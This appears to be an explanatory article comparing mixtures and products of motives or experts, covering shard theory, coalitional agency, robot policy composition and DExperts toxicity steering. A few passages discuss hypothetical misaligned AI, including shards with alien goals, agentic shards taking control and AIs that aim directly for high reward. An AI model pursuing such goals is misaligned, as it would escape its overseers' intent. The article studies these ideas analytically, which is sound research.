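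Lee and colleagues say that the components need not be interpretable by humans or correspond to particular circuits in a trained network. The theorems limit what any set of components could do if combined in this way, but they do not establish that a language model contains a persona with a weight that training raises or lowers.

### Bargaining between motives

Richard Ngo, one of the paper's three authors, has also proposed a looser picture called coalitional agency, in which an agent consists of sub-agents that cooperate and compete, and each of those consists of smaller ones. He started out dissatisfied with the standard way to merge agents that each maximise expected utility, which is to average their utilities. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get. An agent that maximises a weighted average of their utilities can't value a fair division, because it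 gives all the cake to whoever has more weight, or doesn't care who gets it if the weights are equal.

A logarithmic pool averages utilities too and then applies softmax, so with equal weights it would make every division of the cake equally likely.

Ngo suggests that the members instead bargain over a decision procedure in which honesty is each member's best strategy, as when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a slice. A logarithmic pool is not such a procedure. If the juice motive exaggerated by reporting 0.98 for the stove and 0.01 for each alternative, the agent would reach for the stove half the time under the equal pool. The juice motive's welfare, measured by its true utilities, would rise from −1.59 to −1.27, and the safety motive's would fall from −1.32 to −2.31.

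Ngo favours settling disagreements about values by random ballot, in which each option wins with probability equal to its share of the votes. This is the random dictatorship that the paper raises as an objection to linear pools, except that voters can make deals. If the juice and safety motives have half the votes each, and juice votes for the stove while safety votes for walking away, their welfares are −1.68 and −2.31. If both agree to vote for asking an adult, their welfares rise to −1.39 and −0.71.

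However, the deal depends on the safety motive threatening to vote for walking away, even though it likes asking just as much. If it had voted for asking from the start, the juice motive would have had −0.87 and no reason to switch. Ngo acknowledges that random ballots reward members for opening with extreme positions.

One critic replied that if Alice really valued cake in proportion to its amount, she would gladly join an agent that gave all the cake to whichever of the two it could serve with fewer resources, because she would expect more cake on average. Ngo answered that such an agreement rewards both of them for lying about the resources they require, and gives the loser a reason to break it. Another critic argued that a sensible merger should leave no way to help one member without hurting another, and that every merger meeting this condition either maximises expected utility or flips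 a coin between agents that do. A third doubted that an agent needs to be made of parts at all, since a single agent could decide to act as a coalition would recommend.

The argument from efficient mergers is strongest when the members can foresee every choice they will face, while Ngo's proposal is meant for members who cannot. The proposal's relevance to motives depends on whether they can act strategically towards each other. Ngo expects any goal that learns from experience to develop ways of avoiding or winning conflicts with other goals. A motive that makes plans might be able to overstate its case, for instance by steering the child to the kitchen when the adult is out, but a habit of closing brackets cannot.

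## What shard theory claims, and which model fits it

The theorems on pooling describe what follows if an agent's motives combine in a particular way, but not how the motives of a child or a trained network actually combine. Shard theory offers part of an answer. According to LessWrong, Pope and Turner published their main essay in September 2022. Three months later Lawrence Chan, a researcher outside their group, condensed the theory into nine theses, and Turner kept developing it in other posts.

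Five of the claims in these texts are relevant to how motives combine. In their vocabulary, a shard bids for a plan when its activity makes the agent more likely to carry out that plan. A bid can be as simple as a reflex, although the word suggests an auction.

| Claim | Gated mixture | Plain product | Context-weighted product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shard is strongest in situations like those where reward strengthened it | Fits, because the weights vary with the situation | Fits only if each motive's own distribution flattens elsewhere | Fits, because the exponents vary with the situation |
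| Most shards are silent most of the time | Fits | Does not fit | Fits, if the exponents fall almost exactly to zero |
| Shards bid against plans as well as for them | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| A planner turns the bids into one coherent plan | Fits if the gate picks a motive once per plan | Fits if the motives take account of the whole plan | Same as the plain product |
| Reward strengthens the computations that contributed to an action | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits |

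These verdicts are inferences from informal claims. Chan points out that shard theory does not specify what form the bids take, how much weight each shard has or how the bids turn into an action. In a comment on Jacy Reese Anthis's essay *Unpacking "Shard Theory" as Hunch, Question, Theory, and Insight*, Turner wrote that calling shard theory a "theory" may have been a mistake, because it does not yet make precise predictions.

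### How reward builds a shard

The standard example is a baby who drinks some juice. The taste of sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens the computations that led to the drink, such as a reflex to drink juice that is within reach. Turner's *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions* describes how the reflex can spread. Later, when the baby is near some juice, it turns, sees the juice and drinks, and so learns to turn towards juice. Later still, the baby starts further away and wanders until the juice is close. Each success extends the range of situations in which the juice shard is active, and Turner calls such shards self-chaining.

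If reward strengthens the computations that contributed to an action, two motives that contributed differently should change by different amounts. This happens in a mixture, where each expert's update scales with its credit for the action, but not in a plain product where each motive has a logit for every action, because all the motives then receive the same update.

In a context-weighted product, learning changes the exponents as well as the logits. Suppose the juice and safety motives both have an exponent of 1 and the kitchen has its usual rewards. After a burn, the juice motive's exponent falls by 1.98 times the learning rate and the safety motive's rises by 4.89 times the learning rate. The safety motive's exponent rises because that motive had pushed against the action that led to the burn. After the child asks an adult, the juice and safety exponents rise by only 0.05 and 0.09 times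 the learning rate.

### Silence in most situations

Turner pictures a fondness for candy as a few thousand small rules, each with its own trigger. One rule makes a person reach for candy in the middle of their field of view. Another makes getting candy a goal when the person is hungry, has low blood sugar and could obtain some. During a maths exam hardly any of these triggers occur, so the fondness has no effect on the person's answers. Leon Lang states the general claim in *RL training processes create actors, not graders*, a claim-by-claim summary of shard theory. Reward strengthens a computation in a specific context, and the computation becomes active again only in similar contexts.

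If a motive can be inactive in some contexts, that counts against a plain product, which has no way to switch a motive off. Letting each motive's distribution become uniform wherever the motive is irrelevant would fix this, but the result would be a context-weighted product. Inactivity therefore rules out only products in which each motive has the same strength in every context, not multiplication in general.

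In a product, though, dormant motives have to be almost completely neutral between actions. If 1,000 of them each raised the odds of one action over another by 1%, together they would multiply those odds by about 21,000. If they leaned in random directions, their effects would mostly cancel, and the combined factor would typically be about 1.4. In a mixture, dormant motives with a combined weight of 0.01 could not change any action's probability by more than 0.01.

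*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* pairs its doughnut shard with a rival shard for staying thin. The rival also has a bidding power of 10 when there is a mirror in the room. With neither a doughnut nor a mirror in the room, each shard still has a bidding power of 1. If these bidding powers were exponents, both shards would act in that room at the full strength of a plain product, where every exponent is 1.

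### Shards that oppose a plan

Pope and Turner suggest that a juice shard might bid for plans with juice and against plans without it. Some shards might only bid against plans. Turner imagines penalising an AI in training whenever it kills someone, until it has a shard that amounts to "If going to kill people, then don't".

A shard like this works poorly as an expert in a mixture. Suppose the AI has 1,000 available actions, one of them lethal. An expert must assign a probability to every action, so a shard that is indifferent between the 999 harmless ones gives each the same probability. To cut the lethal action's probability by a factor of 100, the gate would have to give this shard a weight of 0.99, and the AI would then choose at random among the harmless actions 99% of the time. In a product, the shard removes the lethal action and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

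A defender of the mixture could drop the prohibition and have the gate take weight away from whichever motive favours killing. But then the gate contains a computation that responds to a context and influences the decision. If past reward shaped that computation, it meets Pope and Turner's definition of a shard, and the mixture's list of experts is missing one shard.

Turner doubts that prohibitions last, even when training instils them. The juice shard leads the baby to more juice, and the reward strengthens the shard again, but a shard against killing does not lead to situations that strengthen it. The learning rule for exponents gives a similar result in the kitchen example. When the safety motive gives the hot stove a probability of 0.02, reward raises the motive's exponent by an average of 0.47 times the learning rate per choice. When it gives the stove 0.0001, the average falls to 0.007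 times the learning rate, because the child almost never reaches for the stove and so has little chance to learn from it.

A strong veto would therefore stay roughly as strong as it was. Chan mentions that regularisation, which many training methods use to favour simpler networks, may remove circuits that do little. If regularisation lowers an exponent that reward no longer raises, the veto could weaken until the child touched the stove again. One burn would then raise the exponent a lot, but an agent could not safely relearn a veto on a lethal action this way.

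### Whether shards add their logits

Turner comes close to describing a context-weighted product. In the comment on Anthis's essay, he considers an agent that learns to solve mazes whose exit is always in the right half. One component might raise the logits of actions that lead right, and if the exits were red, another might steer the agent towards red things. The agent would go right when it saw nothing red and towards a red square when it saw one. In another post, Turner treats the strength of a part of a shard as, roughly, how much it controls the logits for the next thought. Components that add to the same logits multiply their distributions, and here the amount each adds depends on the situation.

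In the version of shard theory that Lang summarises, the active computations run largely independently, and each produces large log-probabilities for the actions it favours. The last layer of the network adds these together and applies softmax. Lang does not know whether this claim is true. Turner gave feedback on an early draft, but that doesn't mean he endorsed the claim.

Other descriptions are less clear. Beren Millidge's *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* describes shards as loosely coupled circuits that compete through a function such as softmax. The circuits form a product if the softmax is over actions, but if it is over the circuits themselves, it is the gate of a mixture.

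Chan's model is a gated mixture. He argues that agentic shards, which pursue a goal strategically in all contexts, will gain control. To illustrate this, he supposes that each shard outputs a single logit and that the agent follows each shard's advice with the probability softmax assigns to it. If training keeps raising the agentic shard's logit without changing the others, the agent follows the others less and less. With two shards, a logit lead of 5 reduces the weaker shard's probability to 0.7%.

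Chan's example is a toy model in a footnote, not presented as the theory's official rule for combining motives, but it shows that the thesis depends on that rule. In a context-weighted product whose exponents don't have to sum to one, one motive's exponent can grow without changing the others. Raising the juice motive's exponent has the same effect as adding copies of it, so with that exponent at 3, a single safety motive would still hold the child back more than half the time.

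### Bids to a planner

In Pope and Turner's account, most shards influence a planner, the part of the mind that puts together a course of action, rather than voting on single actions. For example, a juice shard might bring a memory of drinking juice to mind, because that has led to plans with juice in the past. According to a commenter on Millidge's post, reflexive shards bid directly for an output, such as licking a lollipop in view, while other shards bid for control of an optimisation module. The module then produces the output that scores best across the competing shards.

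Turner's remark about the next thought suggests how a context-weighted product could handle this complication. If bringing a memory to mind counts as an action, the product can combine the shards' influences on each thought, and the thoughts together form the plan. But a series of separate choices may not add up to a coherent plan.

Suppose a child stands between a carton of juice ten steps to the left and a toy ten steps to the right, and has one motive for each. If a mixture picks between the motives at even odds at every step, the child follows the same motive for the first ten steps with probability 2 × (1/2)^10, or about 0.2%, and switches motives 4.5 times on average during those steps. If the mixture picks a motive once per plan, the child always walks straight to the juice or the toy.

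Some dithering is consistent with shard theory. Chan gives the example of a baby who goes back and forth between an interesting adult and a bottle of juice. The theory's account of activation also reduces dithering. Suppose that each step towards an object raises the gate's score for its motive by 1 relative to the other. The first step is a coin toss, but the probability of continuing in the same direction is then 0.73, 0.88, 0.95 and so on. The child walks straight to one of the objects 60% of the time, even though the mixture still picks a motive at every step.

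Multiplying the motives at every step doesn't by itself make the child's behavior coherent. If the juice motive always gives going left a probability of 0.9 and the toy motive always gives it 0.1, multiplying them gives even odds at every step, and the child again keeps the same direction only 0.2% of the time.

Multiplying over whole plans can work much better. Ten steps, each left or right, can be taken in 1,024 sequences. Suppose the juice motive gives the direct route to the juice a probability of 0.9 and shares the other 0.1 equally among the remaining 1,023 sequences, and the toy motive does the same for the direct route to the toy. The product gives the two direct routes a combined probability of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for a mixture that picks one of these motives per plan.

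Multiplying one step at a time also gives 0.95 here, if each motive takes into account the steps already taken. Once the child has gone one step left, they can no longer reach the toy in ten steps, so the toy motive becomes indifferent and the juice motive determines the remaining steps. Coherence depends on whether the motives respond to the plan so far.

Plan-level and step-level products part ways when the motives will disagree later. Over whole plans, the probability of a first action a is

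P(a) ∝ Z(a) Π_i p_i(a)

where Z(a) measures how far the motives agree on what to do afterwards. To get it, one multiplies the motives' probabilities for each way of continuing after a and adds up the results. Multiplying step by step leaves Z(a) out. In the earlier choice between the kitchen and the garden, it was 0.161 for the kitchen and 1 for the garden, so only the plan-level product made the child favour the garden. The plan-level product avoids conflict between motives even when the conflict would end well, as it usually does in the kitchen, where the likely outcome is that the child asks an adult for juice.

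### Which context sets the exponents

An agent that is planning is in one situation and thinking about another, so a context-weighted product needs to specify which situation sets the exponents. Turner describes a man who is kind almost everywhere but becomes abusive towards his wife in one particular vacation home. Because he knows this, he stays away. If the imagined home set the exponents, his kindness would have no influence and his temper would have full control, so nothing would count against going. He avoids the home only if his kindness is active while he plans and applies to what would happen there.

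Agentic shards could gain control in the same way. In Chan's example, a shard for being healthy steers a person away from the candy shop, so the candy shard never becomes active and reward never strengthens it. That works if the exponents depend only on where the person is now. But Lang also allows predictions about the future to activate a shard, so imagining the shop might activate the candy shard in time to influence the decision. These two activation rules predict different behaviour, and shard theory does not currently specify which is correct.

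### Vetoes on long plans

In *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan*, Thomas Kwa raises a problem with prohibitions. He imagines a very capable AI that acts on a vote among its shards, some of which pursue an alien goal while others oppose optimising against humans. As the AI's optimisation becomes more powerful, the opposing shards would accept a smaller and smaller share of the plans, and the AI might do nothing useful.

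This could happen when plans are long. If a prohibition rules out each step with probability 0.1, 12% of random twenty-step plans would pass, but only about 0.003% of hundred-step plans. A planner that discarded every rejected plan would need around 38,000 attempts to find a hundred-step plan that passes, while one that replaced only the offending steps would need about 111 step proposals. Kwa's worry is more serious if the prohibition rules out the plan's purpose, since replacing individual steps would not help.

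Turner once sketched code for a planner that starts with an empty plan, proposes five changes, and accepts the first one that a diamond-seeking shard rates as an improvement. It repeats this until none of the proposals helps. If it added the scores of several shards, it would be searching for the most probable plan under a product of experts, though it would consider only a few plans.

Turner considers that restriction a strength. He argues that a planner searching every possible plan for the highest score would find plans that exploit errors in the shard's judgment. The context-weighted product over all plans is therefore an idealisation of the agents he describes, and an agent that always took its most probable plan would be quite unlike them.

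### Tests on behaviour

To tell the models apart, an observer needs a situation in which two motives conflict but have an acceptable compromise. A mixture that picks one motive per plan produces two clusters of behaviour, one for each motive, while a product puts most of its probability on the compromise. If the agent chooses the compromise more often than it would under either motive alone, as when the child asks an adult 76% of the time, no gate that chooses between the two motives can explain the behaviour.

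The 76% result doesn't rule out a mixture, because the child may have a third motive to ask adults for things, and a mixture that gave it enough weight could reach that figure. Two clusters don't rule out a product either, because a product of two opposed motives can also have two clusters when each motive rates the middle option as low as the option the other favours.

Removing a motive gives more information. If a motive has weight g in a mixture, removing it and rescaling the remaining weights can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/(1 − g). Suppose switching off the safety motive raises the child's chance of reaching for the hot stove from 0.09 to 0.70, as it does in the product. In a mixture, that eightfold increase would require the safety motive to have a weight of at least 0.88. With that weight, the child would have walked away at least 43% of the time before the change,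 but the actual figure was only 15%.

Another sign is the ratio of the probabilities of two actions that the removed motive favours equally, such as asking and walking away. Removing the safety motive leaves this ratio at 5 in the product but changes it from 1.4 to 5 in the equal mixture. An observer can also remove a motive in a situation where it should be inactive. If behaviour changes, the motive was still active, as a plain product would predict.

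Situations with only two options are much less useful for telling a mixture from a product. Suppose the doughnut motive gives eating a probability of 0.8 and the staying-thin motive gives it 0.2, and the room contains a doughnut but no mirror, so the bids are 10 and 1. A mixture weighted 10 to 1 gives eating a probability of 0.75, and a product with exponents of 1 and 0.1 gives it 0.78.

*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* also proposes a test for any shard model. A model fails if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicts what the agent does, or if the function merely lists every situation with the move the agent made there. A reader asked whether requiring shards to be farsighted, roughly like maximisers of expected utility, was what stopped people from explaining any behaviour at all as a shard's bid, and the reply was basically yes. That requirement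 would exclude many of the reflexes that Pope and Turner count as shards, including the baby's first one. Turner has since reported several situational shards in a maze-solving network, but removal tests in networks remain hard to interpret when the other parts respond to the change.

### Whether a network has separate shards at all

All three models assume that the agent's motives are separate parts. Millidge describes two alternatives. In the first, the network does most of its computation on the input side. It chooses an abstract action, such as eating the lollipop, by comparing the present situation with past rewarded ones, and then translates that choice into muscle movements. It might contain "perceptual shards" that each interpret the situation in one way, and no shards that favour particular behaviours. If the network combined shards at all, it would combine their interpretations.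 For example, a child with one perceptual shard that registers a hot stove and another that registers a cold one might settle on a single interpretation before any motive for juice or safety had an effect.

The second alternative is one big circuit, in which every reward slightly adjusts the whole network and no part belongs to a particular behaviour. Calling such a network a product would be true but uninformative, because any policy can be split into factors in endless ways.

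Millidge finds mixed evidence. In Inception V1, an image-recognition network, detectors for curves feed detectors for fur, which feed detectors for dogs, and the circuits are tightly entangled. In transformers, researchers have isolated some circuits for specific jobs, such as continuing a repeated pattern. He suggests that transformers' additive structure may encourage separable circuits. He knew of almost no studies of the internals of reasonably large networks trained by policy gradients, shard theory's main case.

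He also considers the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures that help select actions. They have a Go pathway that excites particular actions and a No-Go pathway that inhibits them. The No-Go pathway resembles bidding against a plan. But on a common account, the basal ganglia keep every behaviour switched off and then release the one with the strongest bid, which is closer to hard routing. The brain could do both, with opposition affecting the strength of each bid before a single winner takes control of the muscles. Keeping behaviours off by default would also avoid the random behaviour that a product produces when none of its motives is active.

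In *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*, Drori tries to make Pope and Turner's definition computable. Drori treats the contextually activated computations as directions in a network's parameter space, and the reinforcement events as the updates that reinforcement learning makes to those parameters. To group similar updates, one would train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each update as a sum of a few of them. Each direction in the dictionary is then a shard.

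A parameter update is far larger than the data that sparse autoencoders usually process, so storing enough updates would take a great deal of memory, and the autoencoder might be too big to train. A hundred or so directions may also be too few to reconstruct the updates. Drori suggests using a subset of the parameters, training the autoencoder during reinforcement learning, and compressing the autoencoder. There is also evidence that reinforcement learning changes language models sparsely, which would help. Drori reports no experiment testing the proposal.

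Drori does not discuss how such shards would combine, but for small updates the answer follows from the definition. Let θ₀ be the network's parameters before reinforcement learning, d_i the direction of shard i, and c_i how far training has moved the network in that direction. Then, to a first approximation,

z(s, a; θ₀ + Σ_i c_i d_i) ≈ z(s, a; θ₀) + Σ_i c_i ∇z(s, a; θ₀) · d_i

The shards' effects on the logits add up, so the policy is approximately a product, with the original network as the default policy. The effect of shard i depends on the situation s, so it can be large in one context and close to zero in another without any gate. The approximation fails if training moves the parameters far enough for the directions to interact. Many researchers expect reinforcement learning mainly to boost or suppress circuits that a language model already has. If they are right, training would change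 the strength of existing motives more than it creates new ones, and the definition would identify those changes in strength.

A different objection is that separate shards might not last. Chan argues that as an AI is trained on a wider range of tasks, fewer goals match the reward on all of them, so training should favour AIs that aim directly for high reward. Such an AI would have one dominant motive in every context, and the rule for combining motives would matter much less.

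Ngo has complained that advocates of shard theory are so keen to refute the idea that agents maximise expected utility that they neglect the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. Turner replied that he had written about this in some detail, but had burned out on explaining the basics and turned to experiments. He also denied that shard theory claims networks are bundles of shallow heuristics, saying the theory is largely about how intelligence builds up from smaller parts.

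In Turner's account of the later stages, as Lang summarises it, a reflective agent notices that its shards work against each other, and the shards bargain to divide the future in proportion to each one's chance of winning an open conflict. The agent then behaves as if it were maximising a single utility function. Lang thinks this idea goes well beyond what the formal theory and the evidence support. Kwa doubts that negotiation explains how people come to their values, and says his own concern for animals came partly from the culture around him and partly from abstract reasoning.

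Even so, the bargain fits naturally with a product. Suppose two shards would win with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and each gives a division of the future a probability proportional to the share it would get. A product with exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 peaks where the first shard gets 70% of the future and the second gets 30%, while a mixture with the same weights peaks where the first shard gets everything.

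## Trained agents that combine skills by mixing or multiplying

Many different sets of motives can produce the same behaviour, so watching an agent rarely reveals how it combines its motives. Engineers can instead build one agent that mixes its skills and another of the same kind that multiplies them, then compare the results. They have done this mainly with robots and simulated bodies. Work on language models has concentrated on multiplying.

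### Simulated bodies that reuse a walk

The usual starting point is *MCP* (multiplicative compositional policies), which Xue Bin Peng and colleagues published in 2019. Three of their simulated bodies walked on two legs: a simple biped, a humanoid, and a Tyrannosaurus with 55 degrees of freedom (independent ways for its joints to move). Each first learned to copy recorded walks and turns, using 230 seconds of recordings for the biped and the humanoid but only 11 seconds for the T-Rex. It then had to apply those skills to new tasks, such as carrying a box to a table or dribbling a football to a target.

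The policy had eight experts and a gate. The gate received the goal and the state of the body, and the experts received only the state. If the experts had also received the goal, one of them could have learned to handle every goal alone. For each new task, Peng and colleagues froze the experts and trained a new gate.

The rule is the context-weighted product, applied to bell curves. An action is a list of target angles for the joints. For the angle of joint j, expert i proposes a mean μ_ij with variance σ²_ij, and the gate gives the expert a weight w_i between 0 and 1. The combined policy is a bell curve with:

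μ_j = Σ_i (w_i / σ²_ij) μ_ij / Σ_i (w_i / σ²_ij)

σ²_j = 1 / Σ_i (w_i / σ²_ij)

An expert can be precise about some joints and vague about others. Suppose one expert gives the hip a mean of 0.5 with variance 0.01 and the arm a mean of 0 with variance 1. A second expert gives the arm a mean of 0.8 with variance 0.01 and the hip a mean of 0 with variance 1. With both weights at 1, the product's mean is 0.495 for the hip and 0.792 for the arm, so each joint follows the expert that is precise about it. A mixture draws one expert, and the joint that expert is vague about moves almost at random.

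The 2019 experiments compared the product with six alternatives:

- training a single network from scratch on each task
- fine-tuning a single network that had first learned to copy movements
- a skill sequence, which chooses one of seven ready-made walks and turns about once a second
- option-critic, which learns its skills ("options") together with rules for when each one ends
- a mixture of experts, which draws one expert at every time step, 30 times a second
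- a latent-code model, in which a single frozen network turns a code of eight numbers into an action

The scores below run from 0 (the lowest possible) to 1. They are averages over about 100 episodes for each of three training runs.

| Task | Scratch | Fine-tuned | Skill sequence | Option-critic | Mixture | Latent code | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk in a given direction, biped | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
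| Same, humanoid | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Same, T-Rex | 0.84 | 0.95 | – | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Carry a box, biped | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Dribble a ball, biped | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Same, humanoid | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Same, T-Rex | 0.07 | 0.07 | – | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
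| Run in new directions, ant | 0.95 | 0.89 | – | – | – | 0.75 | 0.81 |

On the carrying and dribbling tasks, the mixture did no better than training from scratch, and the product did far better than both. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the mixture using only one expert at a time. That is probably part of the explanation, but the skill sequence also used only one skill at a time and still scored 0.55 at dribbling with the biped, where the mixture scored 0.07. The skill sequence kept to one skill for a whole walk cycle, while the mixture could change experts thirty times a second. The mixture also differed from the product in network layout and learning rate, so the table does not isolate the effect of the combining rule.

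The last row shows a drawback of freezing the experts. The ant, a four-legged body, practised running in directions covering three quarters of a circle, then had to run in the remaining quarter. Training from scratch did better than the product on those new directions.

The experts came to specialize in different phases of the humanoid's walking stride. One was most active when the left foot was on the ground, and another when the right foot was.

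### Mixtures that are really products

If all the experts have the same variance, the product averages their proposed actions using the gate's weights. Robotics papers now often call this design a "dense" mixture of experts. In *MAPO*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid controller of this type to copy recorded human movements. Its six experts have no assigned roles. The controller never samples one expert to act, and its output is a single bell curve centred on their weighted average, so its results are evidence about products even though the design is called a mixture.

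The evidence is mixed. With the usual training method, the six experts successfully tracked 83.4% of the training movements, compared with 81.8% for a single network. On a separate set of movements, the experts did worse, at 82.8% compared with 84.4%.

Lim and colleagues attribute the problem to the training method, which limits each update by how far the whole policy has moved. Suppose an update to the experts moves the combined action by +1 and an update to the gate moves it by −1. The combined action does not change, so the limit does not apply, although both parts have changed a lot. If both updates move the action in the same direction, the limit can block changes that would be acceptable separately. Measuring the two parts separately raised success to 86.6% on the training movements and 85.5% on the others, so the way the parts learn mattered more here than having several parts.

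### Products of diffusion policies

Many recent robot policies are diffusion models, which start from a random action and remove noise from it step by step. At each step, a network predicts the noise. Up to a scale factor, this prediction is the negative gradient of the policy's log-probability, so it points away from more probable actions. Log-probabilities add when distributions are multiplied, so sampling with a weighted sum of several networks' noise predictions approximates sampling from the weighted product of their distributions. Hamidieh and colleagues, who also tested their method on image models, derive a correction term that the plain sum leaves out.

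Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Multitask Learning with Factorized Diffusion Policy*, built a robot policy this way. A small gate uses the camera images and joint angles to set weights for four diffusion networks, which are trained together on human demonstrations. They compared it with a single diffusion network and two designs that send each input to a few experts. SDP chooses the experts based on what the robot observes, and MoDE chooses them based on how much noise remains. The comparisons used MetaWorld and RLBench, two sets of simulated tasks such as opening doors and closing boxes. When adapting to new tasks, each policy kept its trained parts frozen and added new ones.

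| | Single network | SDP | MoDE | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld, 6 tasks (% success) | 70.8 | 69.8 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| RLBench, 8 tasks (% success) | 45.6 | 42.1 | 45.0 | 63.9 |
| MetaWorld, 4 new tasks (% success) | – | 90.1 | 90.4 | 92.1 |
| RLBench, 4 new tasks (% success) | – | 38.9 | 55.8 | 79.8 |
| Real arm (successes in 40 trials) | 30 | 28 | 30 | 32 |
| Real arm, new tasks (successes in 40 trials) | – | 24 | 27 | 34 |

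The product led in every row, by a lot on RLBench and by too little to mean much in the first set of real trials. Despite its higher average, it did clearly worse than the single network on one task, lowering a toilet seat, where it succeeded 27.5% of the time and the single network succeeded 64% of the time.

In Liu and colleagues' recordings, different components specialised in lining up the arm, approaching the object and closing the gripper. A later test casts doubt on that specialisation. In *Learning to Be Different*, Laprevotte, Chen and colleagues (2026), whose team shares two members with Liu's, trained the same design again and measured how similar the four components' predictions were, on a scale where 1 means identical directions. The average on RLBench was 0.98, so the components were predicting nearly the same directions, yet the policy still beat a single network by 56.1% to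 44.8%. Something other than specialisation, perhaps size or easier training, must account for most of that gain.

The collapse happens because the training error compares the true noise with the weighted sum of all the predictions. Every component therefore gets the same correction, scaled only by its weight, much as motives in a plain product get equal updates to their logits.

Laprevotte and colleagues added a penalty for components that predict noise in the same parts of the action. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, one component then specialized in the robot's wheeled base and another in its gripper, without being assigned these roles. Average success rose from 17.8% to as much as 23.2%. The gate can weight the components differently in each situation, but after training it gave every component a weight of 0.25 in all of them. The result was a product with fixed, equal exponents,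 and all dependence on the situation was inside the components.

On 25 tasks from a third benchmark, LIBERO-90, the product without the penalty had no advantage. It succeeded between 9.1% and 16.7% of the time, depending on the number of components, while the routing method SDP reached 16.7% and the single network 16.4%. With the penalty, the best products reached 19.3%, which slightly overstates the method's performance because it comes from the best of several penalty strengths. The strongest penalty made the product worse than no penalty at four of the five component counts.

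### The same policies multiplied and mixed

A cleaner comparison would hold the experts fixed and change only the rule. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Compose Your Policies!*, come closest. They took finished robot policies and combined pairs of them with no further training. The experts are whole policies that have learned the same tasks with different networks or cameras. Three of the rules they tried were:

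- a weighted product, which adds the two noise predictions using the best fixed weights from a search in steps of 0.1
- an AND rule, which resets the weights at every denoising step so that the action stays equally probable under both policies
- an OR rule, which samples from a mixture by giving more weight at each step to the policy that makes the current action more probable

The table gives average success rates on four simulated tasks, with 200 attempts per task.

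| Pair | Better policy alone | Weighted product | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy and Mamba Policy | 39.2 | 41.4 | 64.9 | 63.8 |
| Florence Policy and Diffusion Policy | 61.3 | 66.8 | 79.2 | 77.6 |
| Florence Policy and Mamba Policy | 61.3 | 64.6 | 77.6 | 77.9 |

AND and OR score within two points of each other every time, and both beat the weighted product by more than ten. That lead is suspiciously large. When fitting a square nut on a peg, Diffusion Policy succeeds 2% of the time and Mamba Policy 3%, yet their OR combination succeeds 44% of the time. A mixture of two policies that nearly always fail should also nearly always fail, unless switching between them itself helps a lot. Much of the gain probably comes from the changed sampling procedure that AND and OR share, so the comparison between those two is still fair.

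Multiplying in a bad expert can also hurt performance. On a task of striking a block with a hammer, a policy that used three-dimensional point clouds succeeded 76% of the time, and one that used ordinary images never succeeded. Weighted products of the two succeeded at most 61% of the time.

Routing has improved as well. *RoboRouter* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of complete robot policies and a record of how each has performed. For a new task, a language model looks up similar past tasks and hands control to the policy most likely to succeed. This beat the best single policy by more than 3% on 20 simulated tasks and by more than 13% on a real arm. *Abstracting Robot Manipulation Skills via Mixture-of-Experts Diffusion Policies* (Hao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses "sticky" routing, which activates a few skills at a time to match the phases of the task, and reports higher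 success and much less computation than large diffusion models. In *Emergent Compositional Skills in Mixture-of-Experts VLAs* (Shah, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2026), the experts learned distinct low-level movements that many tasks reuse, though the model only matched a single network's success rate.

The 2019 ranking has therefore held only in part. The product still clearly outperforms the mixture in some comparisons, especially when an agent must build on frozen skills. But no later result has shown a gap like 0.78 against 0.07, and the two approaches perform about equally on LIBERO-90 and under Cao and colleagues' AND and OR rules.

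### Experts and anti-experts for words

Language models offer a more direct view of one expert opposing another, because their actions are words. In *DExperts* (2021), the experts are models of a style. A general-purpose base model supplies logits z for the next token, an expert trained on text with a desirable quality supplies z⁺, and an "anti-expert" trained on text with an undesirable one, such as toxicity, supplies z⁻. The combined model samples from:

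softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

α sets the strength of the steering. The combined probability is proportional to the base model's probability times (p⁺/p⁻)^α. The anti-expert p⁻ is an expert with a negative exponent, so outputs to which it assigns high probability become less likely.

Suppose the text so far is "The referee is an" and only three words can follow.

| | idiot | amateur | angel |
|---|---|---|---|
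| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Expert (polite text) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Anti-expert (toxic text) | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Base model times expert | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| All three, with α = 1 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

Both the base model and the expert give "idiot" the highest probability, and multiplying them makes it even more likely. Dividing by the anti-expert's probabilities lowers its probability to 0.07, and with α = 2 it would fall below 0.01. A mixture has no equivalent of this division, because subtracting one distribution from another can give negative probabilities.

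DExperts steers according to context, even though it has no gate and α is the same for every word. After "The capital of France is", polite and toxic writers would both write "Paris", so the expert and the anti-expert cancel and the base model determines the next word.

Negative exponents also let an anti-expert force an action just by giving it an extremely low probability, a danger that ordinary products lack. Suppose there is a fourth word, a misspelling, to which the base model and the expert each give a probability of one in a thousand and the anti-expert one in ten million. Dividing by the anti-expert's tiny probability raises the misspelling's final probability to about 0.75. A decoder can guard against this by considering only words to which the base model gives a reasonably high probability.

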